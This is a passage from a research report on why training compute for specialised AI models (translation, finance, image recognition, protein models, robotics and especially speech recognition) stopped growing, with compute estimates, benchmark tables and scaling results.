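| Image recognition | ViT-22B | February 2023 | 1.9e23 | 14 |
| Finance | BloombergGPT | March 2023 | 2.4e23 | 88 |

Training compute for translation was growing slowly long before general models could translate well. NLLB, Meta's system for 200 languages, used less than three times as much compute as GNMT had almost six years earlier. Transfer from general models cannot explain the slow growth in the first part of that period. The original transformer translated better than GNMT with far less compute, so developers could improve translation through better design alone.

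General models later took the lead. At WMT, the main annual contest in machine translation, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners for 9 of 11 language pairs in 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best systems for most pairs in 2025. Developers still make specialised translation models, but they start from general ones. In January 2026, Google released TranslateGemma, made by fine-tuning its general Gemma 3 models. The 12-billion-parameter version translated better than the ordinary 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Google had trained the 12-billion-parameter base model on 12 trillion tokens, using about 8.6e23 FLOP, or 48 times as much as NLLB. The compute used to train translation models has therefore continued to grow, but very little of it is used to train them specifically for translation.

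Transfer has worked less well for languages with little text on the web. Robinson and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT translated worse than dedicated systems such as NLLB in 84 per cent of the roughly 200 languages they tested.

Bloomberg, which sells financial data, announced a specialised finance model called BloombergGPT at the end of March 2023. The company had built a training set of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text, and trained a model with 50 billion parameters. About two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much larger general model.

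Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two later that year, taking BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's own paper. On questions about company reports, GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and BloombergGPT 43 per cent. GPT-4 was also better at judging sentiment and classifying headlines. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations, scoring 61 per cent to GPT-4's 57. On headlines, a small model fine-tuned for the task beat both.

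The comparison leaves open whether financial text was useful, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 88 times as much compute and also trained it to follow instructions. But it gave other firms little reason to repeat Bloomberg's run, even though doing so would now cost only about $500,000 on rented H800s. FinGPT, an open-source project that began the same year, instead fine-tuned existing language models at a reported cost of under $300 each time. In July 2025, Anthropic began selling Claude for Financial Services, which connects its general model to financial databases.

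In image recognition, the large separately trained model became a component of other models. Google reused ViT-22B in the robot-control model RT-2, and training ViT-22B accounts for about a third of the 5.7e23 FLOP that Epoch AI lists for RT-2. Sharing pretraining across tasks also makes sense because, according to *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025), more pretraining data usually improves results on image tasks more than a larger model or more fine-tuning data does.

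Some developers now train the image component specifically for use in a general model, as Alibaba did for Qwen2.5-VL in 2025. Others are trying to do without an image component, as Chen, Ni and colleagues did in 2026 experiments that fed raw pixels to a language model. Developers also still train image models separately. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, learns from pictures without captions or labels, but it has 7 billion parameters, only about a third as many as ViT-22B.

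Finance fits the explanation best of the three areas, because a general model clearly did better at most of the tasks within months. In translation, transfer explains why nobody followed NLLB with a much larger model, but it doesn't explain the slow growth before NLLB. The vision trend ended partly because developers now record the same kind of training under another label.

### One protein model, many users

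Developers can also share a base model within a single domain. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 biology models released since September 2024 were fine-tuned versions of earlier ones. Meta's ESM-2 was the most common base, with 58 models, followed by ProtBERT with 15, and AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2 with 7 each.

These developers use what ESM-2 has learned about protein sequences to predict, for example, what a protein does or how a mutation affects it. Each developer needs only a small set of labelled examples. A field can therefore produce many new models with very few large training runs.

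Sharing pretrained models explains less about the total amount of compute. Only about 5 per cent of the 1,196 models build on ESM-2, and almost four in five, most of them small, are not fine-tuned from any other model. Even if all 58 developers had repeated the training of the largest ESM-2, at 7.4e22 FLOP each, they would have used 4.3e24 FLOP in total, about a ninth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B.

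Sharing base models also doesn't explain why the largest biology models are not larger, because a model with many users should justify a bigger training run than a model with one. But Meta released ESM-2 for free, so most of the benefit went to others. A company that cannot charge for a base model has little reason to spend more on the next one, however useful it would be to the field.

### Do better language models make better robots?

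Robot developers also start from base models, but they still have to do a lot of training themselves. Physical Intelligence built π0 on an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and Figure built Helix on one with 7 billion. In a Substack essay, ameliakmichael argues that progress in robotics depends only weakly on progress in frontier models. A robot's vision-language model has to understand a command and recognise the objects on the table. Once it can do that reliably, a better one does not help the robot plan its movements.

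The compute figures are consistent with this view. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from 2025, used about 40 times less total training compute than Google's PaLM-SayCan, from 2022, but could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It used the same total as π0, released half a year earlier, so the improvement apparently did not come from a larger base model. However, Physical Intelligence may also have chosen a small base model because robots need to react quickly.

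In Google DeepMind's 2023 tests of RT-2, however, pretraining greatly improved robots' performance in situations that differed from their training. A version with 5 billion parameters trained from scratch succeeded 9 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a version of the same size built on a pretrained model and 63 per cent for a pretrained version with 55 billion parameters. But Google DeepMind also reported that the robot learned no new movements from web data. It only became better at applying the movements it already knew to new objects and instructions, which is close to the distinction that ameliakmichael draws.

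Future models might transfer more to robotics. Ameliakmichael suggests that a capable enough frontier model could direct smaller models that handle the movements, build much more realistic simulations, or work out from ordinary videos which actions a robot should take. The start-up Waddle Labs is already trying to have language model agents control robots. If such methods worked, robots could improve faster than a trend based on hand-collected data would predict. But Ameliakmichael also notes that coding agents have not yet sped up robotics dramatically, perhaps because it needs more data from real robots.

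Barnett speculates that the difficulty of robotics may depend largely on the transfer gap between cheap, plentiful data and robot data. Measuring that gap for base models of increasing size could settle part of this dispute. If the gap hardly shrank as models grew, robot developers would have to keep collecting data and paying for their own training.

### When a domain's own training still pays

With enough data, a model trained from scratch eventually outperforms a fine-tuned one. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on a single language with models of the same size that were pretrained on many languages and then fine-tuned on that one. The fine-tuned models were better at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. By the formula C ≈ 6ND,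 training on that many tokens takes about 1.7e21 to 3.4e21 FLOP.

The crossover comes later for larger models, and it also depends on how long the base model was trained and on what data. Bloomberg had more than enough financial text to pass the crossover with a 2-billion-parameter model, but its model was 25 times that size. Few other domains have hundreds of billions of tokens. DNA is an exception, since Evo 2 used 9.3 trillion letters of it. DNA is also so unlike text that a language model is a poor substitute for a separate training run.

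Developers with much less data can also gain from pretraining their own model if they mix their data into general text from the start. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a team at the data-curation company DatologyAI tested this with 300 million tokens each of music notation, mathematical proofs and chemistry. They pretrained billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5 per cent from one of these domains, and then fine-tuned each model on the same domain data. At 5 per cent, the model trained on the domain data about 33 times during pretraining, but the general text mixed in kept it from simply memorising that data.

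These models reached the same loss as models with ordinary pretraining while using 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens for music, 1.56 times fewer for proofs and 1.4 times fewer for chemistry, the domain closest to web text. On proofs, the model with 1 billion parameters beat one with ordinary pretraining and 3 billion parameters. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of pretraining data matters, but the result is consistent with Barnett's account, in which general pretraining alone leaves a gap.

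Training an existing base model further on a large body of domain text is a middle course that can also take substantial compute. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) describes a 2025 study that trained models of 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters this way on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting texts. The researchers had expected larger models to benefit less, but the specialised models performed better at every size, and their compute advantage grew with size. A better base model can therefore make further training for a domain more worthwhile, although the study measured only how well the models predicted answers to multiple-choice questions.

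Whether pretraining a specialised model saves money also depends on how much people use it, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. DatologyAI estimates that its 1-billion-parameter model becomes cheaper overall than a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model after about a trillion tokens of use, which a company with many customers could reach. But pretraining the smaller model takes only about 1.2e21 FLOP, which costs less than $3,000 on rented H800s, so many companies could do the same without starting a new trend in the largest training runs.

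## Why did speech recognition stop growing as a separate trend?

Speech recognisers now make very few errors on common tests. They often have to run on phones, and many of them borrow a language model that someone else trained. Any of these facts could explain why their training compute stopped growing. On Epoch AI's list of notable models, the change is abrupt:

| Model | Developer | Published | FLOP |
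|---|---|---|---|
| DistBelief Speech | Google | December 2012 | 3.1e17 |
| ReLU-Speech | Google and others | May 2013 | 1.3e17 |
| TC-DNN-BLSTM-DNN | Carnegie Mellon | April 2015 | 1.9e17 |
| Big-Little Net (speech) | IBM | July 2018 | 4.3e17 |
| ContextNet + Noisy Student | Google | January 2020 | 8.2e21 |
| Conformer + wav2vec 2.0 + Noisy Student | Google | October 2020 | 7.6e21 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Facebook | October 2020 | 3.9e21 |
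| HuBERT | Facebook | July 2021 | 5.5e21 |
| Whisper | OpenAI | September 2022 | 4.2e21 |

Training compute for speech recognition rose about 19,000-fold in the 18 months to January 2020 and then stopped rising. It grew 2.6x per year on average between the first and last models on the list, but that average doesn't fit the jump or the years on either side of it. The jump was probably less sudden than it looks, because the list includes only four models from before 2020 and omits well-known ones such as Baidu's Deep Speech 2.

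New training methods made the larger runs possible. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that a typical academic collection of transcribed speech held only about 1,000 hours. Developers then found ways to use recordings that nobody had transcribed. In noisy student training, a trained recogniser transcribes new recordings, and another model trains on those transcripts together with the human ones. In wav2vec 2.0, the model receives a recording with some stretches masked and picks the true content of each gap from about 100 options. By 2021, developers were using a million hours of audio. Speech had nearly caught up with other areas, since ContextNet + Noisy Student used only 13 times less compute than AlphaStar, the largest model of any kind at the time.

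After Whisper, the list has no model built only for speech recognition. Speech is instead one ability of general models, such as Reka Core (8.4e24 FLOP), GPT-4o (3.8e25) and Grok 4 (5.0e26).

### Recognisers missing from the list

The list ends in September 2025 and covers only notable models with a compute estimate, so it could have missed later growth. The largest omission is probably Omnilingual ASR, which Meta released in November 2025 for more than 1,600 languages. Its main part is an encoder, a network that turns sound into vectors (lists of numbers) that represent what someone said. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, describe an encoder with 6.49 billion parameters, which they pretrained with a million updates on 17.6 hours of audio each. The encoder produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound, or 50 per second. If each vector counts as a token,

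D ≈ 17.6 × 3,600 × 50 × 10^6 ≈ 3.2 × 10^12

C ≈ 6 × 6.49 × 10^9 × 3.2 × 10^12 ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is 15 times the compute of ContextNet + Noisy Student. The same method gives rough figures for other recognisers that the list leaves out:

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | OpenAI | 2022 | 1.0e22 | 2.5 times as many passes as the original |
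| USM | Google | 2023 | 1.3e22 or more | 2 billion parameters, one pass over 12 million hours |
| Whisper large-v3 | OpenAI | 2023 | 1.9e22 | two passes over 5 million hours |
| OWLS 18B | Carnegie Mellon and NVIDIA | 2025 | 7e21 | 675,000 updates on 256 clips each |
| Omnilingual ASR | Meta | 2025 | 1.2e23 | as above |
| Granite TurboCTC | IBM | 2026 | 2.4e20 | 470 million parameters, about 1.9 million updates |

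These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The Whisper estimates assume that Epoch AI's 4.2e21 refers to the original model. The USM figure is a minimum because Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023, *Google USM*) may have trained on the audio more than once.

A very large speech recogniser need not take much compute to train. *OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) calls its 18-billion-parameter model, OWLS 18B, the largest speech model in the known literature. Half of the parameters are in the encoder, which receives 25 vectors per second of audio. The other half process text, and a 30-second clip contains far fewer text tokens than sound vectors. Training therefore took no more compute than the 2020 record, and the team never used more than 48 chips at once.

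With Omnilingual ASR included, the training compute record for speech models rose about 1.6x per year from January 2020 to November 2025, so growth slowed sharply but did not quite stop. The record for models of any kind rose about 4,500-fold in the same period, so the gap between speech and the frontier widened from 13-fold to about 4,000-fold. That is much less than the 61,000-fold gap on Epoch AI's list.

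Other large speech recognisers may exist. Chen and colleagues mention two 10-billion-parameter models from 2021 and 2022 that their developers never released. Companies such as ElevenLabs and Zoom don't publish their training compute.

### What a low error rate means

Researchers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number left out, I the number wrongly inserted, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the recogniser writes "the cat sat on a mat today", it has made two errors, one wrong word and one insertion. The correct transcript has six words, so the error rate is 2/6, or 33 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the recogniser inserts enough words.

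The measure also counts harmless differences in style as errors. When Radford and colleagues standardised spelling, contractions and similar details before scoring, error rates on several tests fell by up to half.

The most common English test is LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. In 2015, Deep Speech 2 had a word error rate of 5.3 per cent on its clean portion, compared with 5.8 per cent for human transcribers. Its developers suspected there was little room left for improvement, but by 2021 the best systems had reached 1.4 per cent. Progress has been much slower since. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 1.32 per cent.

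A model can have a very low error rate on LibriSpeech and still make many mistakes on other recordings. Whisper large-v2 and a version of wav2vec 2.0 both have a word error rate of 2.7 per cent on the clean portion of LibriSpeech, but across 13 other English tests Whisper averages 12.8 per cent and the wav2vec model 29.3 per cent. The wav2vec model had learned from LibriSpeech's transcripts, while OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the web. Even Whisper got 36 per cent of the words wrong in meetings recorded with a distant microphone.

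### Do larger recognisers still improve?

The OWLS models are a good test of saturation because Chen and colleagues changed only their size. Every model had the same number of training updates, so compute rose roughly in proportion to size. The table gives error rates in per cent. FLEURS is a test that uses recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences in 102 languages.

| Parameters | LibriSpeech, clean | FLEURS, English | FLEURS, Georgian |
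|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 4.1 | 16.8 | 130.9 |
| 0.5 billion | 2.7 | 11.8 | 117.1 |
| 1 billion | 2.3 | 9.7 | 106.3 |
| 2 billion | 2.2 | 9.5 | 87.4 |
| 4 billion | 2.0 | 8.5 | 74.2 |
| 9 billion | 1.9 | 8.5 | 54.2 |
| 18 billion | 2.0 | 7.7 | 45.1 |

On LibriSpeech, models had practically stopped improving by 4 billion parameters. On the other English test, the largest model still did best, and in Georgian each increase in model size removed many errors.

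Across six English tests, which included meetings, financial calls and parliamentary speeches, the average error fell from 12.1 per cent with the smallest model to 6.3 per cent with the 9-billion-parameter model. Most of that gain came by 2 billion parameters, and going from 2 billion to 9 billion lowered the error only from about 7.1 to 6.3 per cent.

For the 50 languages with the least training data, the average fell from 59 to 45 per cent between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters. But doubling the size to 18 billion parameters brought a median improvement of only about one percentage point for the 52 languages with the least data.

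The plateau on LibriSpeech arose partly because Chen and colleagues chose training settings to make models of different sizes comparable rather than to minimise error. NVIDIA's Canary, with about a billion parameters, has an error rate of 1.5 per cent on the same test, and Granite TurboCTC's is lower still. Developers could therefore reduce errors on clean English speech with better methods or data, without increasing compute.

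### More hours or different hours

Whisper shows a similar pattern for data. Radford and colleagues trained one size of model on different shares of their recordings:

| Hours of audio | Error, English | Error, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The last step multiplied the data by 12.5 but lowered the English error by only one point. If the error follows a power law over that step, the exponent is

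ln(10.9/9.9) / ln(12.5) ≈ 0.04,

compared with 0.17 for the doubling before it. At 0.04, halving the error would take tens of millions of times as much data. For the other languages, the exponent over the last step was about 0.09.

Radford and colleagues give two possible reasons for the slowdown. Recognition may be close to the point where more data stops helping, or the models may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit from so much data. For English, a comparison with professional transcribers supports the first reason. On 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, the human services had a lower error rate than Whisper, but only by a fraction of a percentage point. No system can reach an error rate of zero, because some speech is unclear and some reference transcripts are wrong.

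The kind of data matters as well as the amount. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from 11,000 to 180,000 hours using the same sources, accuracy in many languages soon stopped improving. They then added 180,000 hours from YODAS, a collection of YouTube recordings, and error rates that had levelled off in Korean, Polish and Dutch fell substantially.

Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater diversity. For Korean, quantity explains it equally well, because YODAS raised the supply from 1,000 hours to nearly 12,000. Dutch is better evidence for diversity, since its supply less than doubled. *OLMoASR* (2025) also stresses the composition of the training data. It notes that earlier attempts to reproduce Whisper from academic collections fell short despite improved designs.

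A small amount of the right data can help more than a large amount of compute. Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 16.9 per cent on meetings recorded with close microphones. Granite TurboCTC used about 40 times less compute and had an error rate of 8.3 per cent on a test from the same collection of meetings. Its training data included 150 hours from that collection. The two teams may have prepared the test differently, but the gap is large.

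A shortage of audio probably didn't cause the plateau in compute. Zhang and colleagues describe untranscribed speech as practically unlimited, and Google had 12 million hours of it. At 25 vectors per second, that is about 1.1 trillion tokens, for which the text formula gives a ceiling of 3.5e23 FLOP, over 40 times the 2020 record. This ceiling is unreliable because it depends on how the encoder divides the audio. Halving the length of each piece doubles the number of tokens and quadruples the ceiling. But even one pass through Google's audio would have set a new record for speech.

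Transcripts are scarcer than audio, but speech recognisers can be accurate with fewer of them. On YouTube recordings in 18 languages, USM's error rate was about 19 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for Whisper, although Google used only 90,000 hours of human transcripts. USM had an advantage because it had trained on other YouTube recordings. It also did better than Whisper on two English collections that were new to it, but by a smaller margin.

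### Recognisers built on language models

A recogniser has to choose between words that sound alike, and a language model already knows which words are likely in context. Developers therefore often connect the two, usually with three parts:

1. A speech encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors.
2. A projection layer, a small network, converts these into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for its own tokens.
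3. The language model receives an instruction to transcribe, followed by the converted vectors, and generates the text one token at a time.

All three parts can be trained together, but this takes a lot of compute because the language model is so large. In *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR*, Mu, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared different orders for training the parts, using 10,000 hours of Chinese speech. They joined Whisper's medium-sized encoder to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba. To save compute, they adapted the language model by training a small set of added parameters. They measured the character error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts characters.

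| Order of training | Average error | Compute, relative to the third method |
|---|---|---|
| Projection layer only | 17.8% | 42% |
| Projection layer, then language model | 11.3% | 67% |
| Projection layer, then language model, then all parts together | 10.4% | 100% |
| Encoder alone, then projection layer briefly, then language model | 8.2% | 50% |

Training the encoder first gave the lowest error and used half as much compute as the third method. Only the relative compute figures are reliable, because the published totals seem too low. They are below 2e18 FLOP, but running the encoder once over 10,000 hours of audio would take about 1e18 FLOP, before counting the much larger language model.

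*Index-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar order, in which the developers first train the encoder as part of an ordinary recogniser and then attach the language model. In these systems, the encoder still needs its own training on speech, but it is small compared with the language model.

This design makes the records hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-72B took 7.8e24 FLOP to train, so if Alibaba used the same amount of text for the 7-billion-parameter version, that version took about 8e23 FLOP. Under Epoch AI's rule for base models, the recogniser that Mu and colleagues built would have about 100 times the training compute of ContextNet + Noisy Student, nearly all of it from training on text.

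### The best systems of 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares speech recognisers on several English tests. The table gives its standings at the end of March 2026 for the top five systems, with some others for comparison. Speed is the number of hours of audio a system transcribes in one hour, with all systems run on the same chip.

| Rank or comparison | System | Average error | Speed | What produces the text |
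|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 525 | Decoder without a pretrained language model |
| 2 | Zoom Scribe v1 | 5.47% | not given | Undisclosed |
| 3 | IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | 5.52% | 280 | Language model |
| 4 | NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 418 | Language model |
| 5 (tied) | IBM Granite Speech 3.3 8B | 5.76% | 145 | Language model |
| 10 | NVIDIA Parakeet 0.6B v2 | 6.05% | 3,390 | Small, fast decoder |
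| Lower | Mistral Voxtral Small 24B | 6.62% | 54 | Language model |
| Lower | Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% | 146 | Whisper's own decoder |
| Lower | Omnilingual ASR 7B | 8.14% | 66 | Decoder without a pretrained language model |

Six of the top ten systems use a language model, but the top system does not. A larger language model doesn't guarantee better results. IBM's newer Granite model, with 1 billion parameters, beats its older one with 8 billion, and Voxtral, with 24 billion, does worse than both. The top ten also differ in accuracy by little more than half a percentage point, so a bigger model has little room to improve on these tests.

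By September 2026, a system built on a language model led the ranking, according to Kingsbury and colleagues. A version of Granite TurboCTC with additional training data was only 0.7 per cent behind. IBM had used a language model in training, and the recogniser learned to match its word predictions. This lowered the average error only from 5.83 to 5.75 per cent, and the finished recogniser runs without the language model.

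Language models have changed the way many speech recognisers work, but frontier general-purpose models have not simply replaced them. Most leading systems with public designs are small and built mainly for speech.

### Small models are fast and cheap

Small models make it easier to keep up with a live speaker and to run on low-power devices, which Meta's smallest Omnilingual models, with about 300 million parameters, are meant for. They are also attractive in data centres, where a company may have millions of hours of audio to transcribe. Parakeet transcribes more than 60 times as much audio per hour as Voxtral on the same chip and makes fewer errors.

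A preference for small models keeps training compute low even when audio is plentiful. Granite TurboCTC works with 12.5 vectors per second after its first layers. One pass over Google's 12 million hours would take

6 × 4.7 × 10^8 × (1.2 × 10^7 × 3,600 × 12.5) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP,

less than a fifth of the 2020 record. As in robotics, however, developers could still train a large model and use it to teach small ones. The need for speed also doesn't explain why compute stopped rising in 2020 in particular, because recognisers had to be fast before then too.

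### Why growth slowed after 2020

General models absorbed speech recognition too late to have started the slowdown. The plateau on Epoch AI's list begins in January 2020, and the first general model on the list that handles speech and used more compute than the 2020 speech record is Reka Core, from April 2024. Borrowing a language model may have kept developers from returning to large speech-only training runs, because it was a cheaper way to improve accuracy.

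Cost is not a good explanation either. At the H800 prices used earlier, repeating Omnilingual's pretraining would cost about $270,000, which Google, Meta or OpenAI could have paid at any time.

Saturation fits the timing and the experimental results better. By 2021, the best systems made far fewer errors than human transcribers on LibriSpeech, and by 2022 Whisper was close to professional transcribers on more varied English recordings. After that, more data or larger models brought only small gains in English. Where English recognition was still poor, as in noisy meetings, suitable recordings seem to have helped more than more compute did.

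Errors were still common in other languages, so saturation in English doesn't explain why developers waited so long to train much larger models for them. One possible reason, according to Keren and colleagues, is that work on less common languages is expensive, rarely improves results on popular benchmarks, and often seems less important to researchers. Meta's large run fits this account, since Omnilingual covers over 500 languages that no earlier recogniser supported but ranks only 53rd on the English leaderboard.

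The trend in speech recognition may have continued out of public view, in undisclosed commercial training runs. On long English recordings, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 has an error rate of 7.3 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent for the best open model. Across five other European languages, it leads by 2.7 to 3.7 per cent. Srivastav and colleagues don't know the reason for the lead on long recordings, but suggest that ElevenLabs and its commercial rivals may have tuned their models for particular uses. Much larger training runs could also explain it.
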